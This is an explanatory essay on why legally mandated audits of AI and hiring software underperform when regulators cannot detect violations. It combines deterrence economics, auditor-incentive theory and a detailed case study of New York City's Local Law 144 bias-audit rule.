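# Why mandated AI audits underperform when regulators cannot detect violations

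## What is an audit mandate, and what does a regulator need in order to detect violations?

An audit mandate is a legal duty to have a system, a site or a set of accounts examined and to report or publish the result. Under such mandates in the United States, accounting firms audit the financial statements of public companies, laboratories test children's products, and private certifiers visit producers who label their food organic. Lawmakers have since extended audit mandates to software, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for audits of the companies that train the most capable AI models.

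An audit mandate can be in force for years without anyone knowing how many companies comply. New York City's rule on hiring software, which took effect in July 2023, is an example. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected all the public audit reports they knew of by early November 2024, 44 in total. Nobody knows how many the rule required, because each employer decides for itself whether its software is covered.

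An audit mandate may get weak results because the regulator cannot find out who is breaking the rule. Fines may also be too small to matter, the scope may be too vague to bind anyone, the law may set no standard that a company could fail, and auditors may go easy on the companies that pay them. These problems need different fixes (hiring more inspectors won't help if the fine is trivial), so it matters which of them a given rule has.

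### The chain an audit mandate depends on

For an audit mandate to change anything, a company must decide that the rule covers it, hire an auditor and let the auditor take measurements. Someone must then file or publish the report, someone else must check it, and the company must face consequences for a violation. Each of these six steps can fail without leaving evidence.

The decision about coverage is the hardest to see from outside. Many rules give companies scope discretion, which means they decide for themselves whether the rule applies. A company that decides it is exempt produces no document, and neither does a company with nothing to audit. The New York study *Null Compliance* (2024) uses its title to name the result, in which outsiders cannot call a missing audit a violation because they cannot tell whether the rule applied. The problem is milder where the thing to be audited is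 hard to hide. A regulator can find a nursing home by its address more easily than it can find a scoring model inside a recruitment platform. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared thirteen audit and inspection schemes and observed that companies rarely disclose their use of algorithms, which makes it hard to identify whom to audit.

Outsiders can often see that a company has hired an auditor, but not on what terms. The company may look for a lenient auditor or help set the questions. Car owners who can choose their own inspectors pick lenient ones, according to studies collected by Raji and colleagues. When Pymetrics, a vendor of hiring tests, volunteered for an audit, it helped the auditors frame their questions.

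An audit's findings depend on what the auditor can access. An analysis of monitoring by the accounting firm PwC, also cited by Raji and colleagues, found that its audits had missed several major violations, in part because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. Timing can also affect what an audit finds. In a study of 205 public hospitals in England, patients perceived the hospitals as cleaner during inspection periods. The law may also leave the method open. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), New York's rules leave the auditor or a standards body to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two honest auditors could therefore reach different results on the same system.

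A company that dislikes an audit report may withhold it or publish it where few people will look. HireVue, another vendor of hiring software, commissioned an audit and then required anyone who wanted to see the results to sign a nondisclosure agreement. When a company withholds a report entirely, outsiders cannot tell whether it ever commissioned an audit.

To check an audit report properly, a regulator needs a back-check, which is an independent repeat of part of the auditor's work. Without one, the regulator cannot tell true reports from false ones, and many regulators lack the means to do back-checks. As of 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration largely deferred to manufacturers' own benchmarks on limited, retrospective data when it assessed medical devices that use AI.

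Punishment can fail for reasons that have little to do with detection. New York's law requires employers to report how often their software selects people from different groups, but it sets no rate that counts as failing. An official who understood every report perfectly could still have no grounds to punish an employer for the rates it reported.

Even if each of the six steps worked 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all six would work only about 53 percent of the time (0.9 to the sixth power). In practice, failures probably cluster in the same companies, which would raise that figure somewhat but also concentrate the failures among the companies with the most to hide.

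### Audits, inspections and evaluations

A company's own staff conduct its internal audits. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) lists their purposes as controlling the quality of code, data and models, making the system more trustworthy, and checking compliance before a regulator or the press does. Outsiders do not regard these audits as independent. A third-party auditor is an outside body that checks whether a company's claims are true or whether it has met its legal duties. The company often chooses and pays this auditor. In a government inspection, the public authority chooses whom to inspect, pays for the inspection and uses legal powers to gain access. Inspectors of American nursing homes, for instance, visit the site, read clinical records and conduct interviews.

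Researchers define "third-party audit" differently. Raji and colleagues count any ostensibly independent body engaged for the audit as a third party, including government agencies. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls audits by hired auditors, including the big accounting firms, "second-party" and reserves "third-party" for organisations that have no contract with the developer. These definitions reflect a disagreement about how much a hired outsider adds. Raji and colleagues warn that where the company selects and pays the auditor, sets the scope and the access, and need do little afterwards, the audit may work no differently from one the company runs on itself. Older schemes partly compensate for this. In every scheme they compared where the audited company picks and pays a third-party auditor, the auditor needs some form of official accreditation.

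A model evaluation is narrower than an audit. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power a training run used, and "evaluation" for measuring or analysing the properties of a model, a system or an organisation. An audit uses both to examine a company's activities, records, technologies and claims systematically. If an external evaluator tests whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack, the result describes only the model at the time of the test. It doesn't show whether thieves could copy the model, whether staff are using a stronger version in-house, or whether managers overruled the safety team to meet a launch date. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to judge a whole company from a test of one component. A company can therefore break a legal duty about its conduct even when every evaluation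 of its model finds no problem.

### How a regulator learns of violations

A regulator can learn about violations by inspecting a company, waiting for complaints, or reading the company's own reports. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) describes the same three sources for a legislature overseeing its agencies and finds a serious drawback in each. Direct monitoring takes time and effort. An informed third party spares the legislature that effort, but it has its own interests and may misrepresent what it knows. The agency knows the most about its own conduct but may be the least willing to disclose it.

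The best-known version of this contrast is in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), which distinguishes police patrols from fire alarms. In a police patrol, the overseer searches actively by reading documents, commissioning studies, observing in the field and holding hearings. A fire alarm is a set of arrangements that lets citizens and interest groups do the watching. According to Magazinnik's summary in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, these arrangements give people access to information, standing to challenge decisions in court, and help in acting together. Legislators prefer fire alarms because others do the monitoring and because an alarm points them to matters their voters care about. Congress may therefore still be in control even if it rarely patrols.

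This applies to regulators and companies only by analogy, and the analogy is weak in one respect. An interest group that follows an agency usually knows when the agency has acted, but a job applicant screened out by a program is unlikely to know whether that program should have been audited. Complaint-driven enforcement, in which the regulator acts only after an outsider reports a suspicion, depends on people close enough to the violation to notice it.

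The regulator also needs people whose reports it can trust. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, pointed out that the groups who sound alarms are by definition affected by the decision, so their reports are not automatically credible. Their reports are more credible when they must give something up to report, when they would be penalized for lying, or when the overseer knows they share its goals. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, review two other problems with relying on such reports. An agency's clients complain when it refuses them a benefit but not when it grants one by mistake. And a watcher with extreme views may raise the alarm so often that the overseer stops responding. The first problem matters more for audit rules, because no one will complain about a violation that suits everyone who can see it.

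Lupia and McCubbins count an agency's own reports as a kind of fire alarm. Audit rules should treat self-reporting separately, because the source of the information is also the suspect. Still, their model gives the detection hypothesis its clearest form. An overseer that cannot tell good conduct from bad may have given up control even if it keeps every power to reward and punish. On this view, a regulator with large fines and no information is in much the same position as one with no fines. But they did not conclude that every overseer must patrol. Under certain conditions, an overseer can learn even from potential liars, and it can shape their motives, for example by penalizing lies. Under this theory, a regulator needs some source whose motives it understands, and inspection is only one way to get it.

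### The four parts of detection capacity

Detection capacity is a regulator's ability to find out for itself who falls under a rule, whether they complied and whether their reports are true. It takes a list of who is covered, legal access, independent measurement and expert staff.

A regulator first needs a list of the companies that must report, because it cannot notice a missing report from a company it doesn't know about. Disclosure laws can supply such a list. For example, New York's POST Act requires the city's police to disclose which surveillance technologies they use.

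Legal access means the power to enter premises, demand records or question staff. All thirteen schemes that Raji and colleagues compared provide some access to otherwise confidential information. Outsiders who study AI products without such a right take a legal risk. Researchers at New York University received a cease-and-desist order while examining how Facebook delivers advertisements, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action.

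Independent measurement gives the regulator a figure that did not come from the company. Income tax provides good evidence that this helps. Americans whose banks and employers report their income to the tax authority are far more likely to comply than those who report it themselves. Both groups face the same tax law, which suggests that detection causes the difference, though people who report their own income also differ from employees in other ways.

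A regulator needs expert staff to interpret the information it can access. The proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 called for 75 new posts at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, because the agency lacked people to do the work. The four parts are poor substitutes for one another. For example, an agency with a full right to see training records but no staff who can understand them will detect about as many violations as an agency with no such right.

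### Three tests of performance, and what a short list of violations means

Mandated audits can underperform in coverage, accuracy or effect, and each takes different evidence to show. Coverage is whether the companies that owe an audit have had one. Measuring it requires a count of the companies that owe one, and even the count of finished audits can mislead, since cautious companies sometimes publish audits that the law did not require. Accuracy is whether the reports are true, which only a back-check can settle. Effect is whether conduct changes, and measuring it requires a comparison with companies or periods without the rule.

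An audit rule can succeed on one measure and fail on another. It might cover every company but collect only false reports. Companies might also withdraw a risky system to avoid auditing it, which would improve their conduct even though coverage would look poor. The English hospitals changed their conduct, but perhaps only while inspectors were present. The clearest evidence that weak detection caused any of these failures is a case in which detection changed while the fines, the rule's scope and who paid the auditor stayed the same.

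The number of violations a regulator records is a poor guide to all three. It is roughly V × p, where V is the number of violations companies commit and p is the detection probability, the chance that the regulator finds and proves any given violation. Ten recorded violations could mean that companies committed 12 and p was about 0.8, or that they committed 1,000 and p was 0.01. Recorded violations can even rise when actual violations fall. If new inspectors raise p from 0.01 to 0.2 and companies, fearing detection, cut their violations from 1,000 to 200, recorded violations will rise from ten to 40 and the reform will look like a failure.

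An AI system can have a clean record because no one has checked for the problem, as happened with facial recognition. Raji and colleagues recount that for years the US standards agency NIST regularly tested commercial systems without measuring differences between demographic groups. Its tests revealed the gap only after an outside audit called Gender Shades. The systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.

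A regulator that wants to know V has to inspect some companies that nobody has complained about, chosen at random. The share of that sample in violation is then an estimate for the whole industry, provided the regulator has a list of companies to sample from and its inspectors can recognise a violation.

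## Why would a low chance of detection weaken an audit rule?

The detection probability p affects how many violations a regulator records, but it also influences how many companies commit violations in the first place. The usual account of this comes from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats breaking the law as a gamble. An offender gains Y from the offence and pays a punishment f only if a court convicts, which happens with probability p. The expected value of offending is therefore

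pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

where U is the value the offender places on a sum of money. A person offends when this exceeds what the same time and money would bring in elsewhere.

A company that skips an audit saves the audit's cost, c, but faces a penalty F with probability p. If the company is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about average costs, it complies when c is less than pF. This means p must be above c/F, the break-even chance of detection.

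### A worked example from New York

Under New York City's law on hiring software, each day that an employer uses a covered tool in violation counts as a separate violation. The text of the law on intro.nyc sets the penalty at up to $500 for the first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. *Null Compliance* gives a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, which is 365 days at $1,500 and ignores the lower cap on the first violation. If an audit cost $50,000 (an assumed figure, not a market price), the break-even chance of detection would be 50,000/547,500, or about 9 percent a year.

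But an audit can cost an employer far more than the auditor's fee. New York makes employers publish the rate at which each group is selected, and under a federal rule of thumb, a rate below four-fifths of the most-selected group's may be a sign of illegal discrimination. An employer that publishes such a rate gives evidence to federal officials and to anyone considering a lawsuit. *Null Compliance* points out that discrimination cases can cost much more than the city's penalties, and that employers therefore have a strong incentive not to find out what an audit would show.

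Let q be the chance that the audit produces a damaging finding and L the cost of that finding. The company now complies only if c + qL is less than pF, so the break-even chance becomes

p = (c + qL)/F

If we also assume that q is 0.1 and L is $2 million, the expected liability is $200,000 and the break-even chance rises to about 46 percent, even though the fine and the price of the audit stay the same.

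The answer also depends heavily on the penalty the employer expects. Fisher Phillips, a law firm, notes that the law does not cap total penalties and that failures to notify candidates count as separate violations, so the yearly total could exceed $547,500. It could also be much lower if the city charged the minimum.

| Penalty if the city finds a year-long violation | Break-even chance, audit cost only | Break-even chance with $200,000 of expected liability |
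|---|---|---|
| About $182,000 ($500 a day) | 27% | Over 100% |
| $547,500 ($1,500 a day) | 9% | 46% |
| $1,095,000 (two violations a day at $1,500) | 5% | 23% |

A break-even chance over 100 percent means that the employer would skip the audit even if the city were certain to find out. At the $547,500 penalty, this happens once the employer sees a one-in-four chance of the $2 million finding. Better detection would not change that employer's decision, because the fine is too small. An employer that expects a clean result has a break-even chance of about 9 percent. A modest improvement in detection would therefore persuade the employers with the least to hide to run audits, but not those whose software most needs one.

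The calculation somewhat understates the law's strength, because it assumes that an employer can pay the fine and continue without an audit. If the city also made employers it fined carry out the audit, skipping it would only postpone the cost and the liability. The break-even chance of detection would then be (c + qL)/(F + c + qL), or about 31 percent instead of 46. A regulator that can order an audit as well as fine the company can therefore deter violations with a lower chance of detection.

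### Why self-reporting still needs inspections

A regulator with few inspectors might ask companies to report their own violations. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when violators would do so. A violator that reports itself pays a sanction r for certain, while one that stays silent pays a sanction F with probability p. It reports only if r is no more than the expected sanction for staying silent, pF.

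Most discounts for confession therefore look too small. If New York offered to halve the fine for employers that came forward, only those that put their chance of detection at 50 percent or more would accept. If the chance were 2 percent, an employer would confess only if doing so cost no more than $10,950 in total, including any lawsuits that followed, and if it were zero, only if confessing cost nothing. Kaplow and Shavell observed that real discounts are often modest even where the chance of punishment is well below 100 percent.

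Kaplow and Shavell favour self-reporting overall because it saves inspections. If 200 of 1,000 companies are in violation and a regulator inspects 10 percent at random, it makes 100 inspections without self-reporting. If it sets the penalty for confessing (r) equal to the expected fine for staying silent (pF), the 200 violators confess, and the regulator gets the same deterrence by inspecting 10 percent of the other 800, or 80 companies. But it can't stop inspecting altogether, because the risk of inspection is the only reason anyone confessed. In their model, the optimal probability of inspection is always above zero, however expensive inspections are.

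The same reasoning applies to routine figures, such as a pollution reading or an error rate. A company will report a bad figure truthfully if doing so costs no more than the expected penalty for a false one, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance that the regulator detects the false figure.

Kaplow and Shavell's analysis of inspectors' mistakes is also relevant to vague rules. Suppose that inspectors miss a violation with probability m and wrongly find one at a compliant company with probability w. A company then compares the cost of complying, c, with the reduction in expected penalties from complying, p(1 − m − w)F. If m is 0.3 and w is 0.2, that reduction is half what it would be without mistakes, and the break-even chance in the simple New York example doubles to about 18 percent. A rule with unclear scope will produce both kinds of mistake. Vague scope therefore weakens a rule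 partly by making detection unreliable, although it is usually a rival explanation to weak detection.

Some violators will not report themselves no matter how large the discount on the penalty. Kaplow and Shavell mention people who underestimate the penalty and firms that do not know that a chemical they use is regulated. An employer that has honestly misread the definition of covered software likewise does not know that it is breaking a rule, and it needs a clearer rule more than a higher chance of inspection.

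### What an auditor gains by keeping quiet

A third-party auditor is supposed to provide an independent check, but it can choose not to report a problem it finds. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defines audit quality as the probability, in the market's judgment, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. An auditor that discovers 80 percent of breaches and reports half of those has a quality of 40 percent. Better training and access can raise the share of breaches an auditor discovers, but they don't make it more willing to report them.

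Let K be the value of keeping the client, D the auditor's loss if the regulator exposes a false report, and b the chance of a back-check. If an honest report would lose the client for certain and a back-check always exposes a false one, honesty pays when

bD > K

If the chance of a back-check is 20 percent, D must be more than five times K. If those back-checks expose only half of the false reports they examine, D must be more than ten times K. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, tested back-checks in practice.

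Auditors may also supply some of D themselves. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) explains DeAngelo's argument for this. Audit firms bid low to win a client, learn the client's business, and recover the money in later years, when the fees exceed the cost of the work. The client has power over the auditor because it can take away these later profits by leaving. But an auditor with many clients also stands to lose the profits from all the others if someone exposes a false report. Those profits act as a bond that the auditor forfeits for cheating, so large firms should be more honest than small ones.

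In the example above, if exposure would make all the auditor's other clients leave and each is worth K, a 20 percent back-check keeps the auditor honest when it has more than five other clients. If only a quarter of them would leave, it needs more than 20. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, also treats the spread of an auditor's income across clients as the key private incentive for good work.

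Simunic and Stein were not fully convinced. They objected that the argument depends on auditors having a significant learning curve, which nobody had shown, and that the link between the size of the bond and the chance of discovering a breach was vague. They called the early tests of whether audit firms differ in quality suggestive but inconclusive.

The bond is also weaker when a company buys an audit only because the law requires one. A company that sells shares wants an auditor whom investors trust, so it has a reason to drop one with a record of false reports. An employer that needs a bias audit to post on its website may not need anyone to trust it, and might even prefer an auditor known to be lenient. Exposure then does the auditor little harm unless the regulator adds its own penalty, such as withdrawing the auditor's accreditation.

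### The chance that a complaint leads to a finding

Where a regulator relies on complaints, p is itself a product of several chances. Someone must notice the possible violation, decide to complain and reach the right office, and an official must then recognise the violation. Each chance is conditional on the step before it:

p = P(notice) × P(complain) × P(reach the office) × P(recognise)

New York provides rough figures for the last two. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the state auditors' test calls never reached the right agency. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the auditors also rechecked 32 companies the department had reviewed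 and found 17 potential violations where the department had found one.

If these figures held generally, a complaint would have a 0.25 chance of arriving and a violation would have about a 0.06 chance of being recognized. If we also assume, without data, that one applicant in ten notices a possible violation and that one in ten of those complains, the chance that a given applicant's experience leads to a finding would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.06, or about one in 6,800.

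A large employer has many applicants, which helps with some of these steps. If 1,000 people apply and act independently, the chance that at least one complaint reaches the right office is about 92 percent. But officials who misread one complaint about an employer will probably misread the next one too, so the overall chance stays below 6 percent, less than the 9 percent that the simplest version of the New York example requires. The applicants may not be independent either. If the employer never mentions its software, all 1,000 may fail to notice it, in which case p is close to zero however many people apply.

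The inputs are weak because the state auditors made only 12 test calls, the 17 cases were potential violations, and the department's success rate in a desk review may differ from its rate with a detailed complaint. The structure of the calculation is more reliable than the result. If one step has a 6 percent chance of success, p cannot exceed 6 percent even if every other step always succeeds.

### Companies that comply anyway

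Companies comply with many rules far more often than the formula predicts. Economists call this the Harrington paradox, after Winston Harrington. *Regulatory Dealing* describes it at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which rarely pursues the violations it observes. Violators it does pursue can expect a penalty that is small compared with the cost of compliance, yet companies still comply a significant portion of the time.

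Harrington's own explanation, published in 1988, was that companies deal with a regulator repeatedly. In his model, the regulator puts companies with a record of violations into a group that it inspects more often and punishes more severely. A company can leave that group by complying. A violation therefore leads to both a fine and a period of closer attention, which together may be much worse for the company than the fine alone. *Regulatory Dealing* offers a different explanation, in which the agency tolerates some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere. A low rate of prosecution could then be part of a bargain rather than a sign of weakness. Both explanations require a regulator that can tell who is complying, because otherwise it could neither sort companies into groups nor check that they had kept their side of the bargain.

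High compliance under weak enforcement may be less of a paradox than the averages suggest. Nyborg and Telle (2006), in *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation*, examined enforcement data from Norway, where the authorities inspected firms less than once a year and seldom fined the violators they detected. Serious violations still seemed relatively rare. But when Nyborg and Telle separated violations by severity, they found that minor ones were common and met with lax enforcement, while serious ones were less common and carried a credible threat of harsh punishment. This is about what Becker's theory predicts. The finding covers one country, but it suggests that many firms would skip a required audit if officials treated a missing audit as a paperwork error rather than a serious violation.

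Reputation and norms could also produce compliance that fines alone would not. If R is the damage to a company's reputation when a violation becomes known, and N is the amount its managers would give up to avoid breaking the law at all, the company complies when

c + qL < p(F + R) + N

R and F behave differently when detection is weak, because journalists may discover violations that the regulator doesn't. But R is also multiplied by a chance of detection, since customers and journalists can punish only violations they hear about. With R at $5 million, the break-even chance in the New York example would fall from 46 percent to under 5 percent. Under null compliance, however, outsiders cannot call a missing audit a violation, so the public has little to react to.

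Professional norms work even if the chance of detection is zero. Becker's model allows for norms because the number of offences depends partly on people's willingness to break the law, which he thought education might reduce. An auditor with strong professional norms needs less back-checking because they are reluctant to sign a false report even if nobody would find out. It is less clear how long such norms survive in a market where lenient competitors win the clients.

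New York's law clearly had some effect at a very low p, which the simple formula does not easily explain. Gerchick and colleagues found 44 published audit reports at a time when employers had little reason to fear a penalty. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* also reported that some employers avoided the tools altogether, even without enforcement. Part of the reason may be that employers want to obey the law. Software vendors may also want to advertise good results, and employers may expect stricter enforcement later or decide that a tool that saves little money is not worth even a small legal risk.

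### Could a larger fine make up for weak detection?

The expected penalty is pF, so a regulator that halves its inspections and doubles its fines leaves it unchanged. Becker concluded that if offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and fine those few heavily, because inspectors cost money and fines cost society very little. On this reasoning, New York could fix its law by raising the fine, without hiring anyone. If p is 1 percent and the audit and its liability have an expected cost of $250,000, the fine would have to be above $25 million.

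In Becker's theory, whether detection or punishment matters more depends on the offender's attitude to risk. A risk-averse offender responds more to a given percentage rise in the fine (F), while an offender who enjoys risk responds more to the same percentage rise in p. Becker cited estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States in which p usually had the larger effect, but employers may not respond the same way. In principle, a low F could therefore make a rule fail just as a low p could, and a legislature can't tell from the formula alone which one to change.

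The reason to raise p is that F has practical limits. Companies cannot pay more than they have, so Kaplow and Shavell treat a violator's wealth as the upper limit on the sanction. If an employer has $10 million and compliance would cost it $250,000, no fine it can pay will deter it from violating the rule unless p is at least 2.5 percent. At the one-in-6,800 chance from the complaint example, the fine would have to exceed $1.7 billion.

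Very large fines may also lower p. Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict if the punishment is very severe. Officials might similarly hesitate to ruin a mid-sized employer over a missing report. If a tenfold increase in the fine made them a tenth as likely to impose it, the expected fine would be no higher. Their reluctance would be reasonable where the rule's scope is vague, because some companies facing the fine would have believed in good faith that they were exempt.

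If missing an audit carries the same ruinous fine as falsifying one, a company that has already missed its deadline has little to lose by inventing a report. Economists discuss this problem as marginal deterrence, which Polinsky and Shavell's survey *Public Enforcement of Law* (1998) covers. A legislature that wants honest audits therefore has to keep the fine for a missing audit well below the fine for a false one, which limits how far it can raise the fine for missing audits to compensate for a low p.

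## What happened when New York City required bias audits of hiring software?

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law in the world to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. The City Council passed it in November 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. Researchers have since counted the published audits and checked their contents, auditors have described their work, and the New York State Comptroller has examined the department. But the law has weak detection of violations, loose scope, modest fines and no pass mark, so a poor result could have several causes.

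### What an employer must do

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) places duties on employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. These tools use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the law covers screening at any stage of hiring, not just the final choice. The law doesn't cover software that searches résumé banks for people to invite, because those people haven't applied yet.

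An employer may use a covered tool only if the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, and tell them which qualifications it will assess. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer need not provide one unless another law requires it. The company that built the software has no duties under the law.

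The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and combinations of these. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. Each group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. The ratio is therefore 1 for men and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for women, which is the threshold in the four-fifths rule, the federal rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination. If the tool had advanced 39 women instead of 40, their ratio would have been 0.78, below the threshold.

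For tools that score people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large difference among the top candidates. If 50 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 people, and 15 of them are men and five are women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

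Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer may keep using a tool that advances 50 men and five women under this law, as long as it publishes the figures. Other laws still forbid discrimination, and the department refers discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

New York City's penalty schedule sets the fine at $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 for each one after that. The city can also ask a court to order an employer to comply.

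### How employers can decide that the law does not apply

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rule limits this phrase to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds.

Two employers could therefore use the same software and have different duties. Suppose each ranks applicants by combining scores from the software, an interview and a writing test. An employer that weights these at 40, 30 and 30 percent needs an audit, but one that weights them at 30, 40 and 30 percent doesn't. Applicants can't see the weights, and a regulator can't either unless it asks for them. Even then, an employer whose managers use the software's score informally may have no fixed weights to disclose.

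Industry supported this narrow definition. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) analysed the 46 comments the department received in the last round of its rulemaking. Civil society groups often asked the department to drop the "substantially assist" test, arguing that employers would use it to exempt themselves, while industry commenters wanted to keep it. The department could hardly have removed the phrase, which is in the law itself, but it could have defined the phrase more broadly. Groves and colleagues concluded that lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt.

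### The first count of published audits

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students checked 391 employers in October and November 2023. They searched for audits and notices as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had posted both. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

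The researchers did not conclude that the other employers had broken the law. An employer with no posted audit might not use such software, might not know about the law, or might consider its software exempt. It might still be looking for an auditor, be withholding a finished audit, or have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look. Some of these employers would be violating the law and others would not, but outsiders can't tell which, a situation the researchers called null compliance.

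The 18 audits could mean that anywhere from about 5 percent of covered employers, if all 391 used covered tools, to 100 percent, if only those 18 did, complied with the duty to publish. The study can't narrow this range, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers. Even some of the 18 may not have been covered. One employer posted its audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool fell outside the law's definition.

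The researchers also worked with Consumer Reports to email employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. The replies show how freely employers can exempt themselves, but not how often they do so wrongly. Employers that knew they were violating the law would also have had little reason to reply.

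The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The search may also have missed notices that employers send only after someone applies, as the law allows. Neither limit changes the main finding that a determined outsider could not tell whether most of these employers had complied.

### What the published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues assembled a larger collection of reports, which let them check the quality of the audits. They spent hundreds of hours over 18 months looking for every report posted since the law took effect. The 44 reports they found covered 116 audits, each of one tool for one type of position. They found audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, or roughly ten companies, although an industry report had found that more than 98 percent of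 those companies use software to track applicants. The gap is hard to interpret because much of that software may fall outside the law's definition.

Many of the audits had faults that a reader could see on the page, though not all of these faults broke the law.

| What Gerchick and colleagues found | Share of audits | Status under Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| No date of first use that they could identify | 86% | Employers must publish this date |
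| Race or sex missing for some applicants | 83% | Allowed if the report gives the number |
| No job or position that they could identify | 62% | No duty to name it |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% | Impossible under the law's formula |
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% | Allowed |

An impact ratio above 1 means the auditor did not use the group with the highest selection rate as the baseline. An official who knew the formula could spot this in seconds.

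Missing data matters more than it might seem. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex, and the audit leaves them out. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected every one, the women's selection rate would be 45/150, or 0.3, and their ratio would be 0.6. If the tool advanced all 50, their ratio would be 1.27. In general, if x people are missing from the data, and a group has n known applicants of whom the tool selected s, the group's true selection rate lies between

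s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x)

Gerchick and colleagues ran this calculation wherever a report gave the number of people missing, holding the other groups' rates fixed. They found that 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, where everyone missing belongs to a single group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 percent. These figures show how often a reassuring ratio could be wrong, not how many tools are biased. Some reports lacked demographic data for more applicants than they included.

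About 16 percent of the audit reports used "test data" instead of real applicants' records, which the law's rules allow when there are too few real records. In at least one, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. In another, the test data gave every group the same selection rate. Results like these may have no connection to how the tool treats people, but the department has set no standards for test data, and an employer only has to explain where the data came from.

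An audit may also pool records from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often can't tell how many came from the employer that posted the report. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to include results from the same analyses of HireVue's tools. That may be lawful, but an applicant to JetBlue learns little about how JetBlue uses the software.

The reports were also hard to track over time. Some employers and auditors posted a new report at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. The city keeps no public archive, so the researchers had to save their own copies, and one report disappeared before they could save it. Of the 25 reports they found for 2023, they could match only 13 with a report for 2024. The other employers may have skipped the yearly audit or stopped using the tool.

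### What auditors could see

Some of these faults arose because auditors lacked information. Between July and December 2023, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked on Local Law 144 audits or related services. The employer hires the auditor, but the vendor usually holds the data, and the law doesn't require the vendor to share it. Several auditors said vendors had refused or delayed access, and one described the vendor as the only adversary in the process. Others said nondisclosure agreements between employers and vendors had kept them from the records they needed.

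Even an auditor with access had a lot of freedom to choose which records to use. One told the researchers that it would be easy to pick rows from a client's data that gave excellent results, but denied ever doing so. The department's guide forbids guessing a person's race or sex, but the interviews found that some auditors inferred both from names, and that one client with no data on sex assumed an even split between men and women.

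The auditors also disagreed about what made someone independent. The department disqualifies anyone who works for the employer or the vendor, or who has a financial interest in either, but it keeps no list of approved auditors. According to the interviews, some employers had their audits done in-house, reasoning that another part of the same company counted as independent. This clearly violates the department's guidance, and a phone call to the auditor might have revealed it. Interviews with 16 people can't establish how common any of this was, but they do show that a posted report was poor evidence of a proper audit, and that the department would have needed to check the work behind it.

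### How the department looked for violations

The department had not asked for this job. Vilda Vera Mayuga, then its commissioner, told the City Council in June 2025 that the agency was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, and that the previous administration had given it no new resources for the law. Mayuga also said that the department had not received a significant number of complaints and would continue to take an "education-first approach" (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

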